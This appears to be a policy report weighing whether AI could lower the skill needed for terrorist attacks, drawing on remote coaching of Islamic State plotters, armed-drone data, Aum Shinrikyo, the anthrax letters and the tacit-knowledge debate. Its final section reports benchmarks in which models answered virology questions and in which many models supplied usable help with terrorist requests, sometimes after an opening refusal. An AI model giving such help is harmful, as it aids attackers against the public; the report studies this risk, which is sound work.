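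More recent cases offer mixed evidence. Dass describes several plots in which Islamic State's Afghan branch, IS-K, recruited or instructed people through messaging apps. A UN Security Council report of January 2024 noted unfinished plots in Europe connected to the branch. The attackers who killed more than 130 people in Moscow that March had allegedly received guidance over Telegram. American intelligence had warned Russia beforehand, though it is unclear whether the messages revealed the plot. The attackers also appear to have had support from a network inside Russia, so the death toll is weak evidence of what remote coaching can achieve by itself.

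### A human coach and an AI coach

Remote coaching is the closest precedent for an AI system that answers follow-up questions. With both, a beginner can describe a problem in private, get advice, try it and ask again. In Sydney the coach also checked photographs of the work, which many AI models can do.

A human coach supplied things that a chatbot does not. When one French recruit lost her nerve, Kassim kept her involved by putting her in touch with two women who were planning a different attack. Another coach arranged for a recruit in Virginia to receive $700. The Sydney brothers received most of a bomb. Recruits also valued the approval of someone they saw as a real member of Islamic State. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, expects AI to make low-level attackers modestly more competent,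 but it does not expect a large rise in sophisticated attacks, because those also take trust, money, organisation and experience.

In other respects an AI coach would have the advantage over human coaches, who were scarce. The main English-speaking group had about a dozen members, and airstrikes killed three of them in 2015 and 2016. Dass attributes the sharp fall in coached plots after 2016 to the deaths of coaches and to Islamic State's loss of territory. The messaging apps were still available, so the shortage was evidently of coaches. One AI model can answer many people at once, and killing its users' contacts abroad would not interrupt it.

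An AI coach also changes what the police can see. A recruit looking for a human coach might find an undercover officer, and a real coach might pass the recruit on to an informant. Someone who uses only a chatbot avoids both risks. A company that runs a chatbot may be able to read the conversation, as the operators of older chat apps could, and the records can become evidence. If the user runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no company handles the conversation and there is no second person to identify, so it can be more private than an encrypted chat.

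How well past coached plots predict the effect of AI depends on why they failed. If plotters were caught because they were in contact with a coach, an AI coach could do better. Several American plots fit that explanation, but most of them involved guns or knives, so they are a poor test of whether coaching can teach a difficult skill. The Sydney brothers attempted something difficult, and although they went undetected for six months, they could not make explosives from the coach's instructions.

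## What commercial drones changed

A consumer drone comes with some of the skill built in, instead of trying to teach it to a person as a manual or a coach does. *Moving Targets* (Hambling, 2025) describes the Phantom, an early $629 model from the Chinese company DJI. Its autopilot did most of the flying and could hold it still in a wind. Drones like this let armed groups watch and bomb an enemy from the air, which had previously taken an air force or help from a state.

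### Early attempts and Islamic State's programme

Armed groups had been interested in drones since the 1990s, but *On the Horizon* (Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage, 2025) found few successes before 2014. Hizballah, with Iranian help, launched at least three drones in its 2006 war with Israel, which shot them all down. The Palestinian group Hamas launched at least two in 2014, and Israel shot those down too. In the United States, a physics student named Rezwan Ferdaus planned in 2011 to attack the Pentagon with remote-controlled aircraft, but the authorities stopped the plot.

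Islamic State was the first group to arm commercial drones on a large scale. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) traces the programme back to at least 2015, when fighters were filling in mission forms that included a box for bombing. In October 2016, a drone with a hidden bomb killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining it. By spring 2017, the group was carrying out 60 to more than 100 drone bombings a month in Iraq and Syria. The American general Raymond Thomas recalled a 24-hour period in early 2017 when about 70 drones were in the air and troops could only shoot at them with small arms.

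The engineering was simple. Rassler cites an earlier judgement that a "sophisticated high schooler" could have made the group's modifications. Running a fleet was harder, and the group relied on resources that few violent groups have. It held cities, factories and captured munitions, and a central committee set standards for its workshops. Its buyers, some working through front companies, got drones and parts from at least 16 firms in at least seven countries.

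American military officials believed that the bombs killed more than a dozen people in all. They injured many more. A surgeon in Mosul estimated in February 2017 that one hospital was receiving at least ten patients a day. These figures leave out much of the drones' military value, because the group also used them to guide suicide drivers through the streets and to correct mortar fire. A count of drone deaths doesn't include people killed by mortar shells that a drone helped to aim.

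### Counting the attacks

*Taking Fourth-Generation Warfare to the Skies?* (Haugstvedt and Jacobsen, 2020) lists 440 cases of armed drone use by non-state actors, compiled from news reports and databases. *Still Aiming at the Harder Targets* (Haugstvedt, 2024) extends the list to 1,122 attacks between 2006 and 2023. The Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen, carried out 431 of them and Islamic State 257. The Houthis and other groups with ties to Iran account for 54% of the total. About half of the attacks reached their targets, defenders intercepted 37%, and the outcome of the rest is unknown.

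Haugstvedt found death tolls for 623 attacks, which killed 494 people, or 0.79 per attack. At least 200 of these deaths came from two attacks on military sites in Yemen and Syria, in which the attackers also fired missiles. Without those two, the average falls to 0.47, so at least half of the attacks killed nobody. The toll is low partly because most attacks were on soldiers, bases and other protected targets. Haugstvedt and Jacobsen warned that casualties could rise if groups began to prefer crowds.

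Haugstvedt's dataset almost certainly misses many attacks. At the pace Rassler reports for spring 2017, Islamic State would have carried out between 240 and more than 400 bombings in four months, which is about as many as, or more than, Haugstvedt lists for the group in all years. Haugstvedt could verify only 22 attacks in Mexico, while Mexican officials reported far more without giving details. Small attacks that hurt nobody are probably the easiest to miss, so the true number of deaths per attack could be lower still.

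Drone use has since spread far beyond the Middle East. ACLED records political violence worldwide, and its *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) counts 469 armed groups that used drones in attacks at least once in the previous five years. Of these, 58 first did so in 2025. The other 411 average roughly a hundred for each of the four earlier years, so the yearly number of new adopters may have peaked, even though ACLED describes the growth since 2020 as exponential. Some of the 411, however, could have started before the five years began.

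The groups that have drones are using them much more. According to Greater Belize Media's *Drones Are Becoming Organized Crime's Weapon of Choice Across Latin America*, ACLED has recorded about 670 armed-drone events in the region since 2018, more than 72% of them between January 2025 and August 2026. The Guardian reports that ACLED's count for Colombia rose from 38 attacks in 2024 to 149 in 2025. The defence ministry counted 61 and 333 in the same years. Both counts rose steeply, but the ministry's 2025 figure is more than double ACLED's.

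*African Non-State Actors Put Drones on the Attack* (Dass, 2025) describes how armed groups in Africa first used drones mainly to gather intelligence and later to attack. The magazine ADF reports nearly 60 drone attacks by insurgents across the continent in 2025, almost three times as many as in 2024. JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate, is the heaviest user of drones in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. ACLED attributes more than 100 cases of drone violence since 2023 to the group.

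Drones kill far more people where states supply them. In Sudan, drones killed at least 2,670 people in 2025, according to The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026). That is more than five times the deaths recorded over 18 years in Haugstvedt's dataset. The figure covers strikes by both the army and its opponent, the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, which gets its drones through networks linked to the United Arab Emirates.

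### Why lone attackers have not followed

There is little sign that lone attackers and small cells have taken up drones. Anyone can buy a drone, so these attackers should have adopted them too if drones had lowered the skill floor for everyone. ACLED's count of 469 covers armed groups, so it could not show a rise among individuals. Haugstvedt's dataset could show one because it covers any violent non-state actor, but 91% of its attacks took place in the Middle East and North Africa, and another 49 in Mexico and Myanmar. The rest of the world, including Europe and the United States, had about 50 attacks in 18 years.

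Stratfor's 2018 assessment *When Drones Attack* offers an explanation: the drones that non-state groups had used in attacks carried military munitions, which are hard to get or make in a country at peace. In the chain model, a drone makes it easier to deliver a weapon but not to obtain one. Islamic State had captured stocks of munitions. The Sydney brothers had a coach but no such stocks, and they could not make explosives themselves.

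A lone attacker also has easier options. CSIS notes that guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade, and argues that groups under pressure prefer methods they know will work. So the rarity of drone attacks by individuals doesn't prove that individuals could not carry one out, since some may never have seen a reason to try.

Hambling argues that any actor can now buy drones and carry out precise strikes from a distance, citing a Ukrainian operation in June 2025 that used commercial hardware and software to damage or destroy dozens of Russian aircraft. The operation shows what the equipment can do, but a state at war planned and supplied it, so it is weak evidence of what an untrained person could do with the same parts.

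Organised groups still seem to learn drone skills largely from other people. Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage cite reports that in late 2024 Ukrainian intelligence sent the Syrian rebel group HTS about 150 fast attack drones and some 20 experienced operators. ADF reports that two Somali groups are working with the Houthis to develop drones. Islamic State's Sahel branch reportedly first used drones in an attack on the airport in Niamey, Niger. ACLED suggested that experienced operators from Islamic State's Nigerian branch may have helped.

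Myanmar is the best evidence that groups can learn to use drones without a state sponsor. Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo (2026), in *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups*, attribute the rapid spread of drones there to commercial parts, openly available knowledge, improvised production and informal networks for sharing lessons. However, these groups are resistance forces fighting an army, and they have weapons as well as comrades to practise with.

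### How long defences took

Islamic State's drone campaign collapsed quickly. In September 2017, 11 months after the first deaths, observers reported only seven sightings. It is hard to say how much new defences contributed, because the group was also losing the cities where it built and flew the drones. American aircraft bombed its workshops and pilot schools and killed eight commanders who, according to American officials, ran its drone supply. DJI changed its software to block flights over large parts of Iraq and Syria, but this could not stop drones the group had assembled from other parts.

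The defenders spent far more than the attackers. The Pentagon began a $700 million crash programme against small drones, while Islamic State spent thousands of dollars a month on equipment, according to its records from Mosul. Rassler points out that American officials knew of the group's interest in drones, but the bombing began before they could distribute countermeasures widely.

The recorded interception rate has risen since then. Haugstvedt and Jacobsen recorded 21% of attacks as intercepted, compared with 37% in the longer dataset. If the longer dataset still includes the original 440 cases with the same coding, defenders intercepted nearly half of the attacks added later. But many of the added attacks were by the Houthis and other Iranian-backed groups against countries and warships with strong air defences, so a Syrian or Iraqi infantry unit may be no safer than it was in 2017.

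Ukraine shows how good a defence can become after years of constant attack. When Russia launched 188 long-range drones on 26 November 2024, Ukrainian forces shot down 76 and sent another 95 off course by feeding them false satellite positions, while 17 got through. But Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage also describe newer short-range drones that don't depend on a radio link, so jammers are much less effective against them.

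Defences also spread more slowly than drones do, because they protect only the places where someone has installed them. Drone attacks hit 12 Colombian municipalities in 2024 and 41 in 2025. In October 2023 Hamas used small commercial drones to knock out cameras and communications on the Gaza border, even though Israel had been intercepting drones for 17 years. *Drone Terror Rising* (Solano, 2026) reports that in October 2025, nine years after the first deaths in Iraq, Islamic State's West African branch used armed drones in four simultaneous attacks on Nigerian forces.

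### Whether AI will replace the pilot

In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, Fishman (2026) argues that AI will let ever smaller groups carry out targeted attacks from a distance. Fishman, who once led Facebook's work against terrorist groups, reasons that armies hold back autonomous weapons because the weapons might hit the wrong target, a risk terrorists often don't mind. A group willing to attack civilians could therefore use free, open-weight models that no army would trust. Fishman writes that "raising the capability floor is as revolutionary as blowing away the ceiling", by which he means that the least skilled people will be able to do more. In this report's terms, the skill floor would fall. He expects such attacks within a few years. He discloses a commercial interest as co-founder of a company that sells safety services to AI firms.

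Autonomous targeting exists and is improving. Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage cite reports that by late 2024 thousands of Ukrainian drones were flying into targets without direct human control. One Ukrainian model can recognise 64 types of Russian equipment. Amir (2026) reports in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that in 2026 a Swedish drone chose and bombed a target, though it relied on a map that a person had drawn. An opinion piece, Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), reports that a Russian drone also picked its own target.

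States backed all of these drones. For armed groups, the evidence is mostly warnings. Egozi, in *AI-Enabled Terror*, reports Israeli and other defence assessments that AI navigation could soon make precise strikes possible with far less training. An analyst quoted in Dutch Caribbean News' *Are 'low-cost, high-impact' drones making Sahel fighters tougher to beat?* says offline AI tools are already helping fighters' drones avoid detection and jamming. If so, the tools are helping groups that already fly drones get past defences, which is different from letting beginners fly them without a trained pilot's skills.

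Even in Ukraine, people were still flying most of the drones in early 2025, and Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage found no true swarms, in which drones coordinate among themselves. In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) worries that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting decisions. Fishman concedes that autonomous weapons are "still a work in progress".

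How much skill AI would replace depends on the drone. An ordinary camera drone already hovers and holds its course by itself, so better software would help its pilot little. But pilots wearing video goggles steer the fast attack drones common in Ukraine by hand, at up to 160 kilometres an hour. Ukraine's decision to send operators as well as drones to HTS suggests that good pilots are scarce. AI guidance could lower the skill floor for these drones considerably.

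AI guidance is valuable in Ukraine largely because it lets a drone carry on after jamming has cut its link to the pilot. It would help an attacker less in most public places, which have no jammers. It would help more if cities followed Fishman's advice and protected likely targets with electronic countermeasures, since those work best against drones that need a pilot. In either case, the attacker would still have to obtain a munition.

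### Which technologies spread to violent groups

In *Power to the People* (2019), the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin tries to explain why some technologies spread to violent groups and others don't. She distinguishes closed innovation, where a state or a scientific elite controls access to a technology such as nuclear weapons, from open innovation, where anyone can buy a technology such as dynamite and find new uses for it. According to a review from Air University Press, she thinks violent groups are attracted to technologies that are accessible, cheap, simple to use, easy to carry and conceal, and no longer cutting-edge.

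*Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021) reviews the book and includes Cronin's reply. Dynamite, her first case, was meant for mines and railways. Armies found it unsuitable for artillery, but Russian revolutionaries, Irish nationalists and anarchists adopted it. Alfred Nobel could not control it through patents, and as many as 125 varieties were sold. Governments were slow to regulate a product that industry wanted.

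The Kalashnikov rifle began as a closed technology. The Soviet Union adopted it in 1948 and kept it secret until 1956, then shared it with allies, which made their own. Cronin cites figures showing that rebels won 35% of their wars between 1900 and 1949 and 55% after 1950. She says the rifle was only one of the causes. Colonial empires were collapsing in the same decades, so the comparison has the same weakness as before-and-after comparisons of the internet.

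Deborah Avant, one of the reviewers, asks why Cronin chose these two weapons. The question matters because features drawn from two famous successes might describe many failures equally well. Cronin replies that she wanted to explain the technologies with the greatest impact, and that the book also examines explosives that never caught on, such as guncotton and gelignite. Drones are a fairer test of her theory because she wrote before the surge in their use in Colombia and the Sahel. The test is incomplete because she had already seen Islamic State's programme and expected groups to use more small drones. The spread of drones among armed groups fits her theory well. The theory is less able to explain why lone attackers, who can buy the same cheap and simple product, have mostly not used it.

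Applied to AI, Cronin's list of features fits widely available, slightly outdated models better than the most powerful ones. FFI's *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*, a blog post that sets out the argument, likens today's digital technologies to dynamite rather than nuclear weapons. Cronin was more cautious about AI. According to Jennifer Spindel's review, her book argued that non-state groups were unlikely to get full artificial intelligence but would use autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. The spread of open-weight models has since made that caution look dated.

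The theory fits company-hosted AI less well. Spindel observes that Nobel had no data on who was using dynamite, whereas DJI's drones sent their location back to the manufacturer. A company that runs a chatbot is in much the same position as DJI, but an open-weight model, once released, is more like the Kalashnikov after 1956.

The theory predicts which tools groups will adopt, but not how much those tools will help them. The groups that gained most from drones already had munitions, workshops and people to learn from. If AI follows the same pattern, its use will grow first among organised groups, and lone attackers will gain much only if it helps with the step that would otherwise have stopped them.

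## Groups that tried to make chemical and biological weapons

A group can buy a consumer drone ready to fly, but it usually has to make a chemical or biological weapon itself. Very few groups are publicly known to have tried. Their histories are the best evidence of what stops people who have the will and the money.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The largest attempt was by Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that began as a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s. By 1995, it had about 10,000 members in Japan and controlled some two dozen properties, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. It was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, had predicted an apocalypse and later decided that the cult should hasten it.

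*Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) reconstructed the cult's weapons programmes from interviews and correspondence with its former leaders, some of them on death row. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the project. Japanese investigators had concentrated on the chemical weapons, which had killed people, and had apparently never questioned the key members in detail about the biological ones.

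Aum Shinrikyo's chemists made the nerve agent sarin, and the cult killed people with it more than once. The attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 people and injured 6,252, according to a newspaper column quoted in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011). The cult's biological programme failed. In 1990 and 1993, it released large amounts of what it hoped was botulinum toxin or anthrax, and apparently harmed nobody. Even members who accidentally exposed themselves reported no illness.

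Some of the reasons were organisational. About a dozen insiders did the key work, which protected the secret but kept out people with more suitable skills. Asahara's authority let projects get money and staff quickly, but it also left decisions to people who were poorly placed to judge the science. The cult also lost time because it feared the police, even though they were remarkably lax. When police arrested three leaders in 1990 over a fraudulent land purchase, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It did not resume serious biological work until 1992.

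These problems affected both programmes, so they alone can't explain why only the chemical one worked. Danzig argues in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas in chemistry "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe". The head of the biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and virology but lacked practical experience with bacteria. Danzig's condition about training means that chemistry was easier for a trained chemist, not that anyone could have done it. With only one cult to study, it is hard to separate the difficulty of biology from the abilities of the people who attempted it.

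Bleek thinks the cult most likely never had a harmful organism, and would probably have failed at a later stage if it had. In the chain model, help with only one of those stages would have changed little. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) suggests that the cult's lead biologist, Seiichi Endo, might have succeeded with an AI assistant that gave tailored instructions and helped troubleshoot. That seems possible only if the assistant had helped at several stages and the leaders had taken its advice.

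AI might have made more difference to the cult's choice between staying secret and recruiting skilled people. Yuki and colleagues expect other groups to face the same choice. A group that consults a chatbot gets some expertise without recruiting anyone.

The cult also kept going after repeated failures and accidents, some of which came before its successes with sarin. In the summary that Wittes reprints, Yuki and colleagues conclude that such failures may be "less a source of comfort than a warning".

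### The 2001 anthrax letters

In the weeks after 11 September 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and members of Congress. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. When the Justice Department closed the case in 2010, it said that Bruce Ivins had planned and carried out the attacks alone. Ivins was a long-time anthrax researcher at the US Army's infectious disease institute, according to an official statement quoted in beSpacific's *AP*. If the attribution is correct, one professional anthrax researcher carried out a deadly anthrax attack, which Aum had failed to do with thousands of members and millions of dollars.

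Ivins took his own life in July 2008, before prosecutors could bring charges, so no court tested the evidence. The National Academies' scientific review of the laboratory work, *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011), found that genetic similarities between the anthrax in the letters and in a flask at the institute were consistent with the FBI's account but did not rule out other sources. The US Government Accountability Office's *Anthrax* (2014) found that the FBI had not measured the uncertainty in its genetic evidence. Neither review took a position on whether Ivins was guilty.

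Even if Ivins was the attacker, the case is limited evidence about how much skill such an attack requires. An anthrax researcher has training, materials, equipment and a legitimate reason to use them, and a single case can't show which of these the attack depended on. An AI model could replace only part of the training.

### The argument that tacit knowledge is a barrier

The political economist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has made the fullest argument that written instructions are not enough to make a biological weapon. Her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) compares Aum with the state programmes of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq and South Africa, and draws on interviews with former weapons scientists. She concludes that the main obstacle was building up tacit knowledge, keeping it, and getting specialists to work together, rather than access to materials or technology.

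Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's best evidence in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* is the transfer of an anthrax weapon between two Soviet facilities. A Russian institute designed the weapon and sent samples and extensive protocols to a plant in Kazakhstan, which took five years to produce it. The plant's staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until scientists from the institute came to work beside them, and even then they needed three more years to adapt the process to local conditions. They were professionals with state support, so a novice with the same documents would presumably have done worse.

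Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that some of this knowledge is spread across a team, so no single member has all of it and it tends to disappear when the team splits up. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) discuss the book with her in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*. Egert gives the civilian example of a controversial bird flu experiment that filled eight pages in *Science* but took the scientists ten years to prepare and four to carry out.

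Kathleen Vogel, another scholar of bioweapons programmes, has criticised threat assessments that concentrate on technology and neglect the people and organisations that have to use it. In *AI and bio threat assessments*, Vogel writes that the possibility of AI contributing to bioweapons "remains distant". Vogel also writes that AI can't evaluate the tacit side of weapons work because AI depends on information that people have codified. Vogel is discussing the use of AI to detect weapons programmes, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes a similar argument about using it to run them.

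The state programmes are an imperfect guide to terrorism, however. Jacques Hymans, one of the book's reviewers, points out that a battlefield weapon has to hit a target, act predictably and spare friendly troops. A group that only wants to kill many people can ignore those requirements. Hymans says the 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet facility in Sverdlovsk might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the town, yet by the book's account the Soviet Union did not begin large-scale tests of its anthrax weapon until the late 1980s.

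Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that the leak was an accident and that an agent is not a weapon until someone has developed a way to deliver it. She counts a programme as successful only if its weapon could cause mass casualties when delivered. This definition excludes the Rajneeshees, a religious group that made hundreds of people in Oregon ill with salmonella in 1984. By the same definition, South Africa's programme failed, although Hymans notes that it did its main job of supplying assassination weapons to death squads. The skill floor for the weapons in her book is therefore much higher than for a small or crude attack.

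Bad management also makes it hard to measure how much tacit knowledge mattered. Soviet weapons scientists worked under shortages, political interference and strict secrecy, and the programme was so fragmented that good work at one facility did not spread to the others. Some staff faked their results. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that such conditions made it harder for scientists to create and share knowledge. If so, the five-year delay in Kazakhstan may be partly due to bad management, and a better-run programme might have passed on the same tacit knowledge sooner.

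### The reply from SecureBio

Scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, answered this argument in October 2026 in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. Jia, Bostock, Mak and their co-authors object that people use “tacit knowledge” for everything from handling a pipette to diagnosing a failure that nobody has seen before. They rank these skills by how long a beginner needs to learn them.

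| Skill | Time to learn, as SecureBio's scientists estimate it |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common, documented failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to different equipment or conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

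Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, and they think most of the literature on tacit knowledge is about it. But they argue that the simplest misuse of biology needs only foundational laboratory skills. They consider the Soviet experience a poor guide to the simplest attacks because the staff in Kazakhstan had to adapt a process to a new plant, which is one of the harder tasks.

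American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and 7,500 students enter an international competition in engineering biology each year. These figures have been cited to show that the basic skills are common. But most of these people had teachers, equipped laboratories and no need to hide, so the figures are good evidence that ordinary students can learn the skills and weaker evidence that someone could learn them alone and in secret.

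AI could add only so much by teaching basic skills, because many people already have them. At 131,500 degrees a year, American universities produce more than a million biology graduates in a decade. If foundational skills are enough for the simplest misuse, a very large number of people could already do it, and attacks are rare mainly because hardly any of them want to attack. AI would then matter most for would-be attackers who never studied biology. If the simplest misuse takes more than foundational skills, AI could matter more for the graduates, but only if it helped with the judgement that usually takes years to acquire.

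Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also reject the claim that the need for tacit knowledge is a safeguard. They point to the Norwegian ultranationalist Anders Behring Breivik, who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His case shows that difficult technical work doesn't always require a teacher. It is weaker evidence about biology if Danzig is right that a trained person can follow a recipe in chemistry but needs a feel for living organisms in biology. Breivik's manifesto also recommended anthrax, but Bleek found no evidence that he ever obtained it.

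### Words, pictures and practice

How much AI can help depends on how people pass on a given piece of know-how. Some know-how, such as the small changes a laboratory makes to a standard procedure, is unwritten only because nobody bothered to write it down. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* calls this "weak" tacit knowledge and suggests that AI assistants could supply it. It suggests the same about "communal" knowledge, meaning know-how drawn from several fields. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley uses "communal" for what a team learns by working together, and doubts that AI can supply it. Both could be right, since a model might answer a biologist's engineering question without replacing experienced colleagues.

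A photograph can show whether a result looks normal, which is often hard to describe, and a video can show how an expert handles the equipment. AI models that can examine images, as the coach did in the Sydney plane plot, should help most with common, documented failures. But users can show a model only what they think to record, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that even experts can be unaware of some of the actions that make their experiments work.

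Other skills come only with practice. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera emphasises muscle memory and sense memory, and argues that people learn laboratory skills from hands-on mentors rather than from reading. Jia and colleagues reasonably respond that a skill, such as riding a bicycle, can be impossible to put into words and still take only weeks to learn. But practising in secret is risky, and an AI coach could reduce wasted practice even if it could not replace practice.

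Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also points out that novices can't tell when an AI model's instructions contain a serious mistake. This objection weakens as models become more accurate. Her point about local conditions is stronger because even a perfect protocol may need changes to suit the equipment and materials at hand. A model could suggest those changes, but only if the user notices what is going wrong and describes it correctly.

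Neither side has measured how large the barrier is. Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026) treats the split between knowledge and laboratory skill, equipment and time as an open question. Randomized laboratory trials test this more directly than the history of weapons programmes does.

### How much so few cases can show

Bleek knows of only two attempts by non-state actors to make and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon: Aum's, which failed, and the 2001 letters, which killed people. If we treat these as a random sample, one success in two attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. The two attempts were also so different that their average would mean little.

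Failures that stayed secret would lower the estimated success rate. If five other groups had tried and failed without anyone finding out, the record would be one success in seven, with a range of roughly 0.4% to 58%. Such failures are easy to miss. The authorities did not notice Aum's biological attacks in 1990. In 1993, neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings, and police collected samples but did not test them until after the subway attack. If the cult had stopped before it used sarin, its biological programme might never have been discovered.

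Governments may know of other cases. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), key evidence about malicious actors and the technical obstacles they face is confidential. But even intelligence agencies would probably miss most people who gave up early, some of whom might have continued with an AI model's help.

The small number of attempts could also reflect a lack of interest. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that several senior American public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. Nothing on the scale they feared has happened, but that doesn't show that groups tried and found it too difficult. Egert argues that terrorist groups compare the time, cost and reliability of weapons, and explosives usually do better. The Madrid bombs killed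 191 people, while Aum's subway attack killed 13 after years of expensive work.

Beliefs about how hard these weapons are to make can affect who tries to make them. The al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly saying how easy they were to produce. After his cult's failures, Asahara concluded that the weapons were hard to make, and suspected that American warnings were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. AI could therefore lead to more attempts by making the work look easier, even if it doesn't lower the skill floor.

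Changes since the 1990s have both helped and hindered attackers. When Japanese police had evidence that Aum was making chemical weapons, they couldn't prosecute because no law specifically banned the manufacture of poison gas. A similar group today would probably attract attention sooner. But materials and laboratory services are easier to obtain. In *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?*, Hiebert quotes McKelvey, RAND's president Jason Matheny and a co-author, who say that barriers such as access to laboratories are "falling apart". Lynn Eden, who introduced the roundtable on *Barriers to Bioweapons*, asked whether its argument would still hold for gene-editing tools that appeared as the book neared completion.

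Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that people have predicted since the 1980s that each new technology would make expertise unnecessary, and that the historical evidence does not support these predictions. That record is a reason for scepticism about AI, but not a conclusive one, because none of the earlier technologies could answer a beginner's questions. Buying a service avoids some of the difficult work, but the buyer must still make the parts of the project fit together. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that equipment and materials from different suppliers may be incompatible, which forces a secret programme to do further experiments and exposes the gaps in its knowledge.

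## Tests of what AI models know and what they refuse

Part of the dispute over tacit knowledge is about how well an AI model could advise a beginner whose experiment has gone wrong, which researchers can test by questioning the model. Knowledge tests measure how many difficult questions a model answers correctly, and refusal tests measure how often it helps with harmful requests. Neither kind of test compares people who have AI with similar people who don't, though people often report the results of both as uplift.

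A model may know how to make a dangerous substance but refuse to explain, or it may agree to explain and get it wrong. In *Guardrails Under Test*, Hadley (2026) argues that testers should score knowledge and refusal separately because the two kinds of failure need different remedies.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known knowledge test in this area is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025. They built it with dozens of PhD virologists. Test-takers typically see a description of a laboratory problem, often with a photograph, and must work out what went wrong or what to do next. Many questions cover practical know-how that textbooks leave out, some of which Götting and colleagues call tacit.

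Each question comes with a list of statements, and an answer counts as correct only if it selects every true statement and no false one. This makes scores look low. Someone who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time will get a five-statement question right only 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

Virologists who had internet access and answered questions in their own specialities averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of them. This twofold difference probably overstates the gap in underlying accuracy. If every question had five statements that all had to be judged correctly, and mistakes were independent, 22.1% would correspond to judging 74% of statements correctly, and 43.8% to judging 85%.

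The result is evidence that a model can do more than repeat what textbooks contain. It is weaker evidence about what a beginner would gain, because an expert had already chosen the relevant details and the right photograph for each question. The test also leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so it measures what the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls "risk-relevant virology knowledge rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability".

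AI developers were still using the test in late 2026, though not always in full. The original had 322 questions. Beam's developers started from a version with 279 and dropped the 172 that need images, so their results cover only 107. The omission is serious because a beginner can show a model a photograph of something they can't describe. Beam's developers also ran a newer test with similar questions about human pathogens that biosecurity experts had picked for their potential use in weapons. Stronger models have long since replaced o3, so its score is best read as a minimum for what leading models now know.

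### Why a high score settles little

Knowledge tests were most useful while models failed them. A model that cannot answer specialist questions is unlikely to teach the subject well, so a low score was some reassurance, provided the model had tried to answer. A high score removes that reassurance but does not show that the model is dangerous, because the model may still refuse to help and its user may still fail at the lab work.

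Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model could help a novice make a weapon, and that any such model would pass the test. If only 20% of harmless models would pass, a pass raises the tester's estimate to 36%. If 90% would pass, it raises the estimate only to 11%. A fail would still lower the estimate to zero, but a leading model is now very unlikely to fail.

Harder questions can make a test informative again for a while, but they may measure expertise that attackers don't need. SecureBio's scientists argue that the simplest misuse of biology takes only foundational laboratory skills. If they are right, a model could fail questions that most professors get wrong and still teach a beginner enough to be dangerous. Some trials have since taken a more direct approach by giving the questions to novices with and without AI.

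### Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark

Hadley runs Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that keeps a list of real cases in which attackers used AI. In July 2026 it published what it describes as the first benchmark built specifically for terrorist misuse. Its testers put harmful requests to 27 models from companies in the United States, China, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates, and graded nearly 2,500 responses, about 92 per model. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), the press release for the benchmark, gives that figure as the number of prompts rather than responses. The testers asked each question once, in English, with no follow-up, and covered 26 of the roughly 150 kinds of misuse the organisation had listed.

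The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, they opened with a refusal or warning and then supplied the content. About a third of responses gave what the organisation calls usable uplift, meaning help beyond what someone could easily find through a web search. If none of the outright refusals counted as usable uplift, roughly three-quarters of the other responses did.

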